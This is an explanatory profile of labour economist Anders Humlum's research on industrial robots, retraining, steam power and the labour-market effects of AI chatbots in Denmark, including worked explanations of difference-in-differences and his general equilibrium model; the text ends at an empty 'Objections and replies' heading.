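# Anders Humlum, economist of automation, AI and work

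## Humlum's career and the Danish data he works with

Anders Humlum is a Danish labor economist at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. He studies how automation and artificial intelligence affect workers and firms, mostly with register data, the records that the Danish state keeps on every resident and employer. His subjects range from steam engines to industrial robots to AI chatbots. Chicago Booth summarizes the method his studies share as collecting detailed data on who adopts a technology, then tracing what happens to employment, wages, firm survival and profits.

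Other economists cite Humlum mainly for two results. Acemoglu et al. (2025) count his 2019 paper among the studies that find robots harm production workers. He is also regularly cited in the debate over AI and jobs for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in Denmark two years after the release of ChatGPT.

That finding entered a debate in which forecasts differed widely. Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Many studies identify the occupations with tasks that chatbots could speed up, then check how those occupations have fared. Humlum's data show which workers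 and workplaces actually use the tools, and such evidence is scarcer. Papers on the American labor market therefore tend to cite the Danish result as a counterweight. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), for example, contrasts it with US payroll data in which employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025.

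### Career, funders and collaborators

Humlum began as a research assistant at the Economic Council of the Labour Movement, a Danish think tank with ties to the trade unions, where he worked from 2010 to 2014. His CV of November 2023 lists a B.Sc. in economics from the University of Copenhagen (2013) and an M.A. (2016) and Ph.D. (2020) from Princeton. His advisor was Stephen Redding, a specialist in international trade, and the econometrician Bo Honoré and the labor economist Alex Mas sat on his committee. Trade economics influenced his job market paper, the paper a new Ph.D. uses to apply for academic posts. In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019), Humlum identified robot purchases from customs records and modeled workers' moves between occupations with tools economists had developed to study trade liberalization.

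From 2020 to 2022 he held a postdoctoral position, the Saieh Family Fellowship, at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. He joined Booth as an assistant professor in 2022 and still held that rank in mid-2026, when he was also a Fujimori/Mou Faculty Scholar, according to RFBerlin's *Anders Humlum* page. In the 2025–26 academic year he taught competitive strategy and a course on topics in labor economics.

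He also belongs to three research networks. The title page of the March 2026 chatbot paper lists him as affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists. His 2023 CV did not yet list this affiliation. In November 2025 he became a research affiliate of RFBerlin, a labor economics institute of the Rockwool Foundation. He joined IZA, a labor economics institute in Bonn, in April 2023. IZA has since gone into liquidation, but a research institute in Luxembourg now runs its network of scholars, and IZA's *Anders Humlum* page still lists him as a member.

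The Rockwool Foundation is also the largest funder on the CV. Its research unit gave Humlum and other recipients $1.2 million for a project on automation, offshoring and multinational firms. The Becker Friedman Institute and two other Chicago centers, one for applied AI and one for entrepreneurship, gave $85,000 for the survey work on generative AI. The Economic Policy Research Network gave a shared grant of $40,000 for a project on retraining at work. No AI company appears among the funders of the chatbot paper, though Humlum and Vestergaard thank Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for research assistance.

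Emilie Vestergaard, Humlum's co-author on chatbot research, works at the University of Copenhagen's Department of Economics. So does Jakob Munch, who arranged data access for the robot paper and has since become Humlum's most frequent collaborator. Humlum and Munch have studied workers who retrain after an injury, with Pernille Plato, and which kinds of help get unemployed people back to work, with Mette Rasmussen. Bjørn Meyer is Humlum's co-author on AI and the returns to different college majors. The steam project, with Richard Hornbeck, Martin Rotemberg and Shanon Hsuan-Ming Hsu, is the exception to the Danish pattern. For that work, Humlum, Hornbeck and Rotemberg are digitizing American manufacturing censuses from 1850 to 1880.

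### What the registers record

Nearly everything else relies on the registers, which are valuable because they can be combined. The central one for the chatbot study is a monthly register of employees, which Danish tax authorities compile and Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, standardizes. It records monthly earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job in the country since 2008. Separate registers cover age and gender, personal wealth, and the revenue and employment of firms.

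Each resident of Denmark has an identity number that links these registers, and researchers see it only in anonymized form. For a bookkeeper in Aarhus, for example, one row of the employee register shows her number, her workplace, her occupation code and what she earned in March 2023. Researchers can use the same number to find her age in the population register and her savings in the wealth register. They can also identify everyone else at her workplace and follow colleagues who leave to their next jobs. Economists call this matched employer-employee data because it shows which worker is at which workplace in each period.

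Humlum's robot paper uses an older and coarser version of the same idea. Its annual worker data cover the entire population, its firm data cover every private-sector firm, and a third register links the two by recording whom each firm employs in week 48 of the year. Customs records use the same firm number, so Humlum can link a firm's import of an industrial robot to the pay of its factory workers.

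The registers lack some information that matters for studying AI. They don't show what people do at work or which tools they use. They include only recorded hours, so a salaried employee who now finishes the week's work by Thursday will probably look the same as before. Occupation codes become outdated because employers often fail to update them when someone changes roles within the firm. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared the codes with what workers reported, the two agreed for 87% of respondents. They agreed for all teachers but only 69% of marketing professionals. Firm accounts reached only to 2022 when they did the analysis, so the chatbot study covers pay and employment but not revenue or profits.

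### Surveys through the digital mailbox

Finding out who uses chatbots requires a survey, which is unusually easy to run in Denmark because every Dane has a digital mailbox for official post and Statistics Denmark can send invitations to it. Humlum and Vestergaard used this system to invite 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, the first in November and December of 2023 and the second a year later.

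The researchers invited people in 11 exposed occupations: teachers, journalists, software developers, IT support staff, office clerks, legal staff, accountants, financial advisors, and people who work in marketing, human resources or customer support. Within each occupation they drew workplaces at random and invited everyone there who did the relevant job, except at the largest workplaces, where they drew individuals. Inviting whole groups of colleagues lets the researchers check one person's report that the employer encourages chatbot use against a coworker's answer. In 2024 they could do this for roughly 17,000 respondents.

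Humlum and a division head at Statistics Denmark signed the letter, which described a ten-minute questionnaire and offered entry into a prize lottery. Three reminders followed. Because the invitations were sent by identity number, each response was already linked to a person in the registers, so the researchers didn't have to ask people what they earned. The 2024 round yielded 24,796 complete, linked responses, or 21.6% of those invited, compared with about 20,500 in 2023.

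With a response rate near one in five, the survey may overrepresent people who like chatbots, since they may be keener to answer questions about them. The registers also cover people who ignored the letter, so Humlum and Vestergaard could compare respondents with everyone invited. Respondents in 2024 were about three years older than the average invitee and earned slightly more, but the share of women was the same. To check for differences the registers don't record, such as enthusiasm for AI, Humlum and Vestergaard varied the lottery prize at random between 1,000 and 10,000 kroner (very roughly $150 to $1,500). A bigger prize draws in people who would otherwise not have responded. If they answer like everyone else, reluctance to respond probably has little to do with chatbot use.

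Workers offered larger prizes answered much like everyone else, and were at most about two percentage points less likely to have used a chatbot for work. The check is clever but limited. The largest prize raised the response rate only from 20% to 23%, so the check reveals something about people whom a larger prize could persuade to answer, but not much about the great majority who didn't respond whatever the prize.

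### How far Denmark resembles the United States

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Denmark resembles the United States in the relevant ways, which matters because data from an unusual country would be of limited use. Danish workers took up chatbots at rates similar to those of American workers. Hiring and firing costs are also low by international standards and close to American ones, so an employer who wanted fewer clerks could reduce their number fairly quickly.

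Danish pay may be able to respond to a new tool within two years, even though about 65% of workers belong to a union, against roughly one in ten Americans, and collective agreements cover 81%. Wage setting has decentralized a great deal since the 1980s, and many agreements now leave the actual wage to the firm and its employees. Among workers under collective agreements in the 11 occupations, about 59% have their pay set entirely at the firm. Another 22% have a centrally bargained minimum with local negotiation on top, and 19% have centrally set wages. The mix varies enormously by occupation, with central agreements setting pay for 96% of covered teachers and essentially no software developers. If rigid wages were hiding an effect of chatbots, the effect should appear first among developers, and the Danish data make it possible to compare them with other occupations.

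Other differences are harder to test from inside Denmark. The country combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and publicly funded retraining, so losing a job to a machine may do less harm there than in the United States. Denmark has no equivalent of the giant American technology companies, so if AI changed hiring at those companies first, the change would appear late in Danish registers. Because the country is small, estimates for single occupations also have wide margins of error. The 11 occupations employ about 284,000 people, and the 2024 sample includes only 325 whom the registers classify as journalists. Humlum and Vestergaard write only that their insights "may extend" to other advanced economies. That seems about right for pay and hours in ordinary workplaces, but I would be more hesitant to apply their findings to Silicon Valley.

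### Difference-in-differences

With adoption and pay in one dataset, the tempting move is to compare people who use chatbots with people who don't. The trouble is that adopters differed from non-adopters before the technology existed. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing changes over time. Here is an example with invented numbers, in kroner of monthly pay:

| Invented example | Before chatbots | After chatbots | Change |
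|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 40,000 | 42,500 | +2,500 |
| Non-adopters | 37,000 | 39,000 | +2,000 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in non-adopters' pay from the change in adopters' pay, which gives an estimate that chatbots raise pay by 500 kroner a month. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would suggest 3,500 kroner, but most of that gap was there from the start. Looking only at adopters over time would suggest 2,500 kroner, which includes the pay growth that everybody had.

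The 500 is an effect of chatbots only if both groups' pay would have risen equally without them. Nobody can observe that. What researchers can do is look at the months before the technology arrived: if the two groups were already drifting apart, the assumption is in trouble. Humlum and Vestergaard do this month by month, with an equation of the form

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t' X_i + \sum_{\tau \neq \text{Nov 2022}} \beta_\tau A_i \mathbf{1}\{t=\tau\} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

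Here $Y_{it}$ is the outcome of worker $i$ in month $t$, such as the logarithm of earnings, and $A_i$ equals one for adopters. $\alpha_i$ captures permanent differences between workers, such as talent. $X_i$ contains occupation, age, gender and experience, and its coefficients can change each month, which allows young workers' earnings, for example, to grow faster. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. Each $\beta_\tau$ measures how the gap between adopters and non-adopters in month $\tau$ differs from the gap in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Values near zero before that date support the assumption, and values after it are the estimated effect.

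However much data it uses, the method cannot detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If chatbots in the invented example had also cut everyone's pay by 1,000 kroner, both groups' pay changes would be 1,000 kroner lower and the answer would still be 500. Economists call this the missing intercept. It matters for AI because some of the feared effects would work this way, for instance if firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them, whether or not they had adopted it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates toward zero. In the robot paper, Humlum addressed the problem with a general equilibrium model, which covers the whole economy, including the people and firms that never adopted the technology.

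## Studies of industrial robots, steam power and retraining

Humlum built that model for *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, a study of who gained and who lost when Danish factories installed industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble. He released the paper in November 2019 and revised it in November 2021. In two later studies, he and his co-authors examined whether retraining helps people who can't return to their old line of work.

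### Finding robot buyers in customs records

Humlum estimated that Danish factories imported 95% of their robots from 1993 to 2015. Industrial robots have their own product code, so customs records show which firms imported them, when, and at what price.

The difficulty is that many importers never use the robots themselves. Wholesalers resell them, and specialist firms called integrators install them in other companies' factories. Humlum started from 11,773 import events, each one a firm importing in a given year, and narrowed the list in five steps:

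| Step | Import events left |
|---|---|
| Keep firms already active three years earlier | 5,935 |
| Drop wholesalers | 2,016 |
| Drop integrators | 1,375 |
| Keep industries where at least half of importers told a survey they use robots | 776 |
| Keep firms with only one sizable production site | 454 |

The last step matters because customs forms identify the firm but not the factory, and the effect of a robot in one of ten plants would barely show up in the firm's total payroll.

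According to the appendix, Humlum used an older, broader customs category that includes robots to keep enough cases for the statistics, so some of the 454 purchases may have been other machinery. The survey step reduces this risk but can't remove it.

The average firm that adopted robots spent about $600,000 on them, and 70% of adopters bought them in only one year. Humlum therefore treats adoption as a one-time decision. Customs records don't include firms that bought through a Danish distributor, so for the national total he used a 2018 survey by Statistics Denmark. In that survey, 31% of manufacturers used robots, and these firms made 54% of manufacturing sales.

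### What changed at the firms

The typical robot adopter had nearly 60 employees in the year before its purchase, compared with about 11 at a randomly chosen firm in the same industry. Humlum therefore paired each adopter with a non-adopter in the same industry that had similar sales, a similar share of pay going to line workers, and similar recent trends in both. He then used difference-in-differences to compare the paired firms over the four years after the purchase.

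Adopters' sales rose by about 20% relative to their matches. Their wage bill for production workers, such as welders and assemblers, fell by about 20%, while their wage bill for tech workers (engineers, researchers and skilled technicians) rose by about 30%. The total wage bill grew by 8%, less than sales, so wages fell as a share of sales. The 20% fall for production workers combines any changes in their number, hours and pay.

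All this assumes that the paired firms differed only in how costly or troublesome robots were for them to install. The pairs looked alike on features Humlum hadn't matched, and their average pay differed by less than 0.1%. But a firm that bought robots because it expected a big new contract would have grown anyway, and nothing in its earlier accounts would have set it apart from its match. Humlum excludes this case by assuming in his model that firms decide on robots a year ahead, without knowing the coming year's shocks. That assumption is common in this literature, and the data can't really test it.

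### From firms to the whole economy

Even a perfect comparison of firms with and without robots would not show how robots affected Danish wages overall. Two furniture makers might each sell 100 tables a month. If one buys robots, cuts its prices and sells 110 while the other drops to 90, the comparison shows a gain of 20 tables, although their combined sales are unchanged. Wage comparisons have the same problem, known as the missing intercept. Welders who leave the first firm look for work at the second, which holds down wages at both, and a comparison between the firms misses this shared effect.

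The general equilibrium model brings these effects back in. It represents competition between manufacturers with a demand curve:

$$Y_{jt} = Y_{Mt}\left(\frac{P_{jt}}{P_{Mt}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ is what firm $j$ sells in year $t$, $P_{jt}$ is its price, $Y_{Mt}$ is total demand for manufactured goods and $P_{Mt}$ is the average manufacturing price. Humlum takes $\varepsilon = 4$ from earlier research. When robot adopters cut their prices, $P_{Mt}$ falls. If it falls by 1%, a firm that keeps its old price loses about 4% of its orders, as long as total demand stays the same.

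Workers in the model choose each year among six kinds of job: production, tech or other work, in either manufacturing or services. Switching is costly, and workers who change occupation leave behind skills that are useful only in the old one. Humlum estimated the costs from the actual moves of Danish workers. Production workers find it hard to get into tech jobs. Changing sector within the same occupation is easier, and every kind of move gets harder with age.

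To solve the model, Humlum first guesses the future path of wages. He works out which firms would buy robots and which workers would change occupation at those wages, then checks whether employers want as many workers of each kind as are available. If they don't, he adjusts the wages and tries again until supply and demand match in every year.

### Who gained and who lost

Humlum ran the model once with the actual spread of robots and once with robots too expensive for anyone to buy. Humlum estimated that robots raised average real wages by 0.8%. Production workers in manufacturing earned 5.4% less than they would have without robots, and tech workers in manufacturing earned 3.3% more. The other groups gained between 0.4% and 1.3%. Manufacturing production workers make up only about 3% of Danish employment, so the average could rise despite their losses.

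Older production workers bore most of the loss. A 58-year-old welder who becomes a technician gives up more welding experience than a 30-year-old would and has far fewer years to recover the cost of the move. For younger workers, the chance to move into better-paid occupations offset much of the fall in production wages.

Switching also helped the production workers who stayed, because each departure made them scarcer and supported their pay. In the model, the wage loss is about 40% if no workers switch in response to robots, roughly eight times the loss with switching.

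The 5.4% figure depends heavily on how readily workers move when another occupation pays better. Humlum's estimate from his own data implied that workers respond far less to pay differences than earlier studies had found, but he used a central value from the literature instead. With his own estimate, fewer people would have left production work in the model, and the wage loss for those who remained would presumably have been larger. The model also assumes that everyone has a job until retirement, so it excludes the losses of a laid-off welder who never works again.

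Several of these figures changed between the two versions of the paper:

| Estimate | November 2019 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average real wages | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| Production workers in manufacturing | −6% | −5.4% |
| Tech workers in manufacturing | +2.3% | +3.3% |
| Production workers' loss without switching | five times larger | eight times larger |
| Average robot spending per adopter | $311,000 | $597,000 |

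The main results for firms stayed the same. The paper does not appear to have been published in a journal. Humlum's November 2023 CV still listed it as a working paper and named no journal.

### A tax on robots

In 2017 the European Parliament voted down a proposal to tax robots. Humlum used the model to estimate the effects of such a tax in Denmark if it added 30% to the cost of adopting robots from 2019, either for ten years or permanently. Without a tax, 58% of manufacturers would have robots by 2029. The permanent tax would lower that share to 53% and the temporary one to 50%. The temporary tax would delay more purchases because firms would wait for it to end.

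Neither tax does much for the workers it is supposed to protect. Production workers in manufacturing gain 0.01% to 0.02% of a year's GDP in total, while workers as a whole lose about 0.9%. On those numbers, the tax would look worthwhile only to a government that cared 50 to 100 times as much about a production worker as about the average worker. Humlum calls the tax "an ineffective and costly way to redistribute income" to production workers.

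That verdict excludes the tax revenue, which would be worth about 10% of a year's GDP under the temporary tax and 30% under the permanent one, summed over all future years and discounted to 2019. Humlum acknowledges that the government could make every worker better off by distributing this revenue suitably, if it gave no weight to lost profits. He warns against relying on that result because the model holds the number of manufacturers fixed. A real tax might drive some out of business, which would also hurt workers.

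The model's results also depend on other assumptions. It treats the Danish economy as efficient before the tax, except for firms' markups over cost, so a tax has little to correct. It also assumes that a Danish tax would not affect the world price of robots and that firms correctly foresee future adoption costs.

### Growth at competitors' expense

Some economists doubt that growth at robot-adopting firms is good evidence of robots' effects, since those firms may be taking customers from their rivals. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) tested this in *Robots and Workers* with Dutch data for 2009 to 2020. They also used import records to identify adopters, and found 218 among about 47,000 firms. Relative to similar firms, adopters raised output by about 15% and total hours worked by 4%.

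The robot adopters' competitors shrank. Acemoglu and colleagues measured robot adopters' share of sales in each narrow industry. Industries that buy robots may also be changing in other ways, so the researchers used earlier robot adoption in South Korea and Taiwan to isolate the part of the trend that didn't originate in the Netherlands. A typical increase in competitors' adoption (one standard deviation) reduced a non-adopter's output by 4.4% and its hours worked by 6%.

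The Dutch wage results closely resemble Humlum's, but mostly by coincidence. At adopting firms, hourly pay fell by about 5% for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3.5% for everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues compare workers at adopting firms with workers elsewhere, whereas Humlum compares Denmark with a hypothetical Denmark that never had robots. The Dutch estimates also shrink to about −1% and +1.5% when the researchers follow the same individuals over time, and the −1% is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Much of the original gap existed because future adopters already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots don't do.

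Humlum's model accounts for lost customers, since every price cut by an adopter takes orders from other firms. His 0.8% average gain is net of those losses. An appendix calculates how much of the profit from robots firms take from one another. Humlum finds that the permanent tax would cost manufacturers 31% of a year's GDP in lost value if these transfers are ignored, but just under 1% if they are counted, because a firm that buys fewer robots also takes fewer customers from its rivals. With transfers counted, the tax revenue would far exceed the lost profits. This result is in tension with the paper's case against the tax, and Humlum leaves the issue for future research.

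But he did not measure what happened to competitors. The size of their losses in the model follows from the borrowed value of $\varepsilon$ and from treating all manufacturers as equally close rivals. A furniture maker with new robots takes business mainly from other furniture makers and hardly any from dairies. The Dutch estimates are therefore better evidence of the harm to close competitors, but estimating the effect on wages across a whole country still requires a model like Humlum's.

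### Retraining after a work accident

Humlum speculates that Denmark's generous retraining subsidies helped so many workers leave production jobs. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, *American Economic Review*, May 2025) provides evidence on retraining after accidents at work. Like automation, a severe back injury reduces what someone can earn from manual labor. Injuries are easier to study than automation because accidents happen more or less at random among people in the same occupation.

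In the working paper version, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) found that injured workers' earnings fell by 40% and did not recover. Only about 13% had enrolled in a degree program ten years later, nearly all in a bachelor's. Around half of those injured between the ages of 20 and 25 pursued higher education, compared with almost nobody over 50.

People who return to school probably differ from those who don't, so instead of comparing them directly, the researchers used a quirk of Danish admission rules. A trained carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's program in construction architecture, while a landscape gardener with otherwise similar training must finish high school first. Workers with and without direct access had similar school grades, family backgrounds and earnings before their accidents. The two groups also fared alike after temporary injuries, which don't lead people to retrain,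 and among the oldest workers, who don't return to school either way. These checks make it hard to argue that people with access were simply more capable.

Workers who retrained because they had access ended up earning 25% more than before their injury. Without retraining, they would have lived entirely on disability benefits. Humlum and colleagues calculate that the government recovers its spending on tuition and income support four times over. They estimate that a retraining rate of 33% would be best for society, well over twice the actual rate. The gap is widest among workers in their forties, of whom only 6% retrained, although subsidies would have paid for themselves for 34%.

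Workers who retrained mostly built on their old trade. In the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025), Humlum says that none of the craft workers took up programming. In a follow-up working paper, *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato found benefits beyond earnings. They estimate that retraining prevents one case of depression for every three injured workers, and about as many among their partners.

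The fourfold return does not apply directly to people who lose their jobs to machines. It is so high because the alternative for injured workers was a lifetime on benefits, while a healthy welder whose factory buys robots will often find another job. Automation can also affect everyone in a trade at once. If thousands of carpenters retrained together, they might push down pay in construction architecture. Humlum and colleagues allowed for such wage effects and found that their recommended rates still held, but only for injured workers, a much smaller group.

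### Training for unemployed people

In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025) estimate how classroom training affects healthy people who have lost their jobs. They rely on the near-random way Danish job centers assign people to caseworkers. Some caseworkers send many of their clients to training and others send few, so two similar people can get different help by chance.

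Classroom training raised employment by 29% two years after job loss. The estimate applies only to people whose caseworker determined whether they received training. It is valid only if caseworkers who favor classes don't help their clients more in other ways, such as by pushing them harder to apply for jobs.

A simple comparison of trained and untrained job seekers makes the classes look much less useful. The Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back* attributes this to trainees having poor job prospects from the start.

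The gains came after people finished their courses. Some programs raise employment mainly because people take a job to avoid attending, but Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) found no such pattern in an earlier version of the study. Training helped people change occupation, and it helped most when companies were moving their old kind of work abroad. Nurses, firefighters and others at low risk of offshoring gained almost no working hours, according to Chicago Booth's *How Should We Help Workers Exposed to Offshoring?*. The researchers therefore recommend reserving classroom places for workers at high risk. That advice seems more useful than the 29% average, because results differed so much between people.

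The estimate has changed slightly from 25% in the March 2023 version. By November 2023, the *Journal of Political Economy* had asked for a revision, but the study was still a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in May 2025.

### Steam power in American factories

*Gaining Steam*, Humlum's project with Hornbeck, Hsu and Rotemberg, is about who adopted steam power in nineteenth-century American manufacturing. His 2023 CV lists it as work in progress, with the subtitle *Incumbent Switching and Entrant Leapfrogging*. Incumbents are established factories that might replace their existing source of power, such as a water wheel. Entrants are new businesses that can begin with steam and so leapfrog the older firms. The robot model leaves out entrants. It keeps the set of manufacturers fixed, so technology spreads only as existing firms adopt it. If new firms drive the change, a study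 that follows established ones will miss much of it, including the jobs that disappear when an old mill closes.

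## The Danish study of AI chatbots at work

Humlum and Vestergaard began surveying Danish workers about ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after its release. They first asked who had adopted it and what kept others from using it. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reported answers from about 18,000 people in the 11 exposed occupations. It appeared online in December 2024 and in the January 2025 issue of *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their main study added a second survey in late 2024 and followed workers' pay and hours through December of that year.

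### Who took up ChatGPT

In the first survey, 41% of respondents had used ChatGPT for work. The share ranged from 65% among marketing professionals to 12% among financial advisors. Younger and less experienced workers used it more. Users had also earned slightly more than similar colleagues before ChatGPT existed, which complicates any later comparison of their pay.

Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Differences in their jobs explain little of this, because the gap was still 12 points between coworkers at the same workplace with similar tasks. Women and men had similar expectations of the tool, and both thought it could halve working time in a little over a third of their occupation's tasks.

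Among workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it in the next two weeks. Of those holding back, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted use, while fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Humlum and Vestergaard also showed a random group of respondents expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save them. Those workers became more optimistic and remained so two weeks later, but they didn't use ChatGPT any more than the others did.

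Training seems to matter for the gender gap in chatbot use. The first version of the main study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reported a gap of about 12 points in workplaces without employer encouragement, 5 points in workplaces with it, and 3.6 points where employers provided training. This fits the 2023 answers, in which women cited a lack of training more often than men. But employers chose whether to offer courses, and those that did may differ in other ways. The figures also count anyone who has ever used a chatbot at work, and encouragement without training may even have widened the gap in frequent use.

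### What changed at work

The second survey produced about 25,000 usable responses from 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard compared respondents with everyone invited, varied the lottery prize, and looked at the 1,773 people who abandoned the questionnaire partway. Of these, 58% had used ChatGPT for work, compared with 49% of those who finished, but the group is so small that including it would raise the overall share by less than one percentage point.

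By late 2024, about 43% of respondents reported employer encouragement. Another 21% had permission to use chatbots, and only about 6% faced a ban. Many of the encouraging employers also provided training or an enterprise chatbot, usually a version of ChatGPT adapted to the company's data and security rules. Use rose steeply with these initiatives, even after Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for occupation, age, gender and experience:

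| What the employer did | Ever used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No initiative | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, enterprise chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Firms of similar age, size and productivity often differed in whether they encouraged workers to use chatbots. Such characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, which makes it easier to find comparable workplaces with and without encouragement.

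Humlum and Vestergaard estimated time savings from how often people used chatbots and how much time they said they saved on the days they used them. Someone who saves 15 to 60 minutes once a week counts as saving 37.5 minutes of a 40-hour week, or about 1.6%. The average user saved about 3% of working hours. Marketing professionals saved 6.1%, software developers 5.6% and teachers 0.7%.

Experiments in some of the same occupations have often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard attribute much of the difference to how rarely workers use chatbots in ordinary jobs. The typical user used one only every third or fourth day. Even on those days, the saving averaged 6% to 7%, because people did much of their work without a chatbot.

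Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users whose employers had no chatbot initiatives reported entirely new tasks, compared with around 17% of those whose employers did. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking a chatbot's output or making sure people used it properly. Another 26% involved fitting chatbots into existing routines, such as writing a company's usage policy. Most of the rest involved drafting, brainstorming and analyzing data with AI. Some people who had never used chatbots also had new work. Of the teachers in this group, 10% reported extra work, largely from monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

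### Pay and hours

In the 2024 data, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't have caused them.

Economists have made this mistake before. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that workers who used computers earned more, and attributed much of the premium to the computers. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later found a similar premium for workers who used pencils.

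Humlum and Vestergaard first tracked the gap month by month. For their headline estimates they adapted the monthly equation to measure one effect for each year:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t' X_i + \delta A_i t + \beta_{2023} A_i D_{2023,t} + \beta_{2024} A_i D_{2024,t} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Most terms mean the same as in the monthly equation. The new ones are:

- $\delta A_i t$ allows adopters' pay to grow steadily faster or slower than other people's. Humlum and Vestergaard included it because adopters' pay was growing slightly faster even before ChatGPT.
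- $D_{2023,t}$ equals one in 2023 and in December 2022, and $D_{2024,t}$ equals one in 2024.
- $\beta_{2023}$ and $\beta_{2024}$ are the estimated effects: how far adopters' pay departed from its steady path in each year.

The estimated effects of chatbots on earnings, hourly wages and hours all centered on zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The results were similar for daily users, people who had started by 2023, and those who reported saving more than an hour a day. No single occupation showed a significant effect, though the margins of error for individual occupations are wide. Software developers saw no change either, even though individual firms set their pay, so rigid national pay agreements are unlikely to explain the result.

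Chatbots spread gradually, so any effect on pay might also build up gradually, and the trend term $\delta$ would absorb part of it. The monthly estimates omit this term and rule out effects larger than 3%, which is probably the safer bound for a slow-building effect.

Earlier research cited by Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers typically receive 5% to 15% of a gain in their firm's productivity. At that rate, a 3% saving would raise pay by less than half a percent, far too little for this study to detect. The study should have detected the effect if employers had passed on the whole saving. The null result therefore excludes large early effects on pay but is compatible with small ones of the usual size.

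### Moving to a new occupation

The registers do show one change, in moves between occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard took each worker's occupation in December 2024 and counted the hours the person had worked in it each month since 2021. Someone who became an IT support specialist in 2023, for example, has zero hours in that job before the move. After November 2022, adopters' hours in their latest occupation rose by the equivalent of about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-adopters. With the trend term included, the estimate falls to 1.3% but remains about 4% for daily users.

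The effect is clearest for moves into IT support, followed by moves into office work. No effect appears for moves into teaching or accounting, which require years of formal education. The earnings of adopters who changed occupation also grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people enter better-paid occupations by supplying expertise they lack. They acknowledge that causation could also run the other way, with people who have just changed jobs turning to chatbots to help them adjust. The survey can't show which came first because it recorded whether people had used chatbots by late 2024 but not exactly when they started. The 12-point figure is also weak evidence of a benefit from AI because it compares people who changed occupation with a group made up mostly of people who didn't, and those who move often do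 so for better pay.

### The test on early-career workers

The best-known evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, they found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since generative AI became widespread. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

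Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap had widened to 19% by August 2026. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. In their revised paper, they call the patterns descriptive and note that the patterns weaken after adjusting for education and that some of the divergence began before generative AI.

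Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark among young workers, including software developers, legal professionals and marketing professionals. Unlike the American researchers, they could compare workplaces where employers encouraged chatbot use with workplaces where they didn't. The share of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the same way at both, and the data ruled out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

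That bound allows a rough calculation of how much of the national decline chatbots could explain. About 43% of workplaces encouraged their use. If each had suffered the largest decline consistent with the data, the combined effect would be:

$$0.43 \times 0.33 \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points}$$

The actual share of early-career workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8% between October 2022 and December 2024. Employer encouragement could therefore account for at most about a quarter of the fall.

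But this calculation treats workplaces without encouragement as unaffected by chatbots, and many of their employees used them anyway. Encouragement raised the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot by about 36 points. If the effect on young workers instead depends on use, the largest decline consistent with the data is 0.33 / 0.36, or about 0.9 points, between a workplace where nobody uses chatbots and one where everyone does. Around 60% of respondents had used them, so the upper limit for the exposed occupations as a whole is roughly 0.55 points, nearly the entire fall. The central estimate is still close to zero, but this higher limit makes the Danish evidence against an AI effect on young workers less conclusive than it appears from the 0.14 figure.

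### Objections and replies

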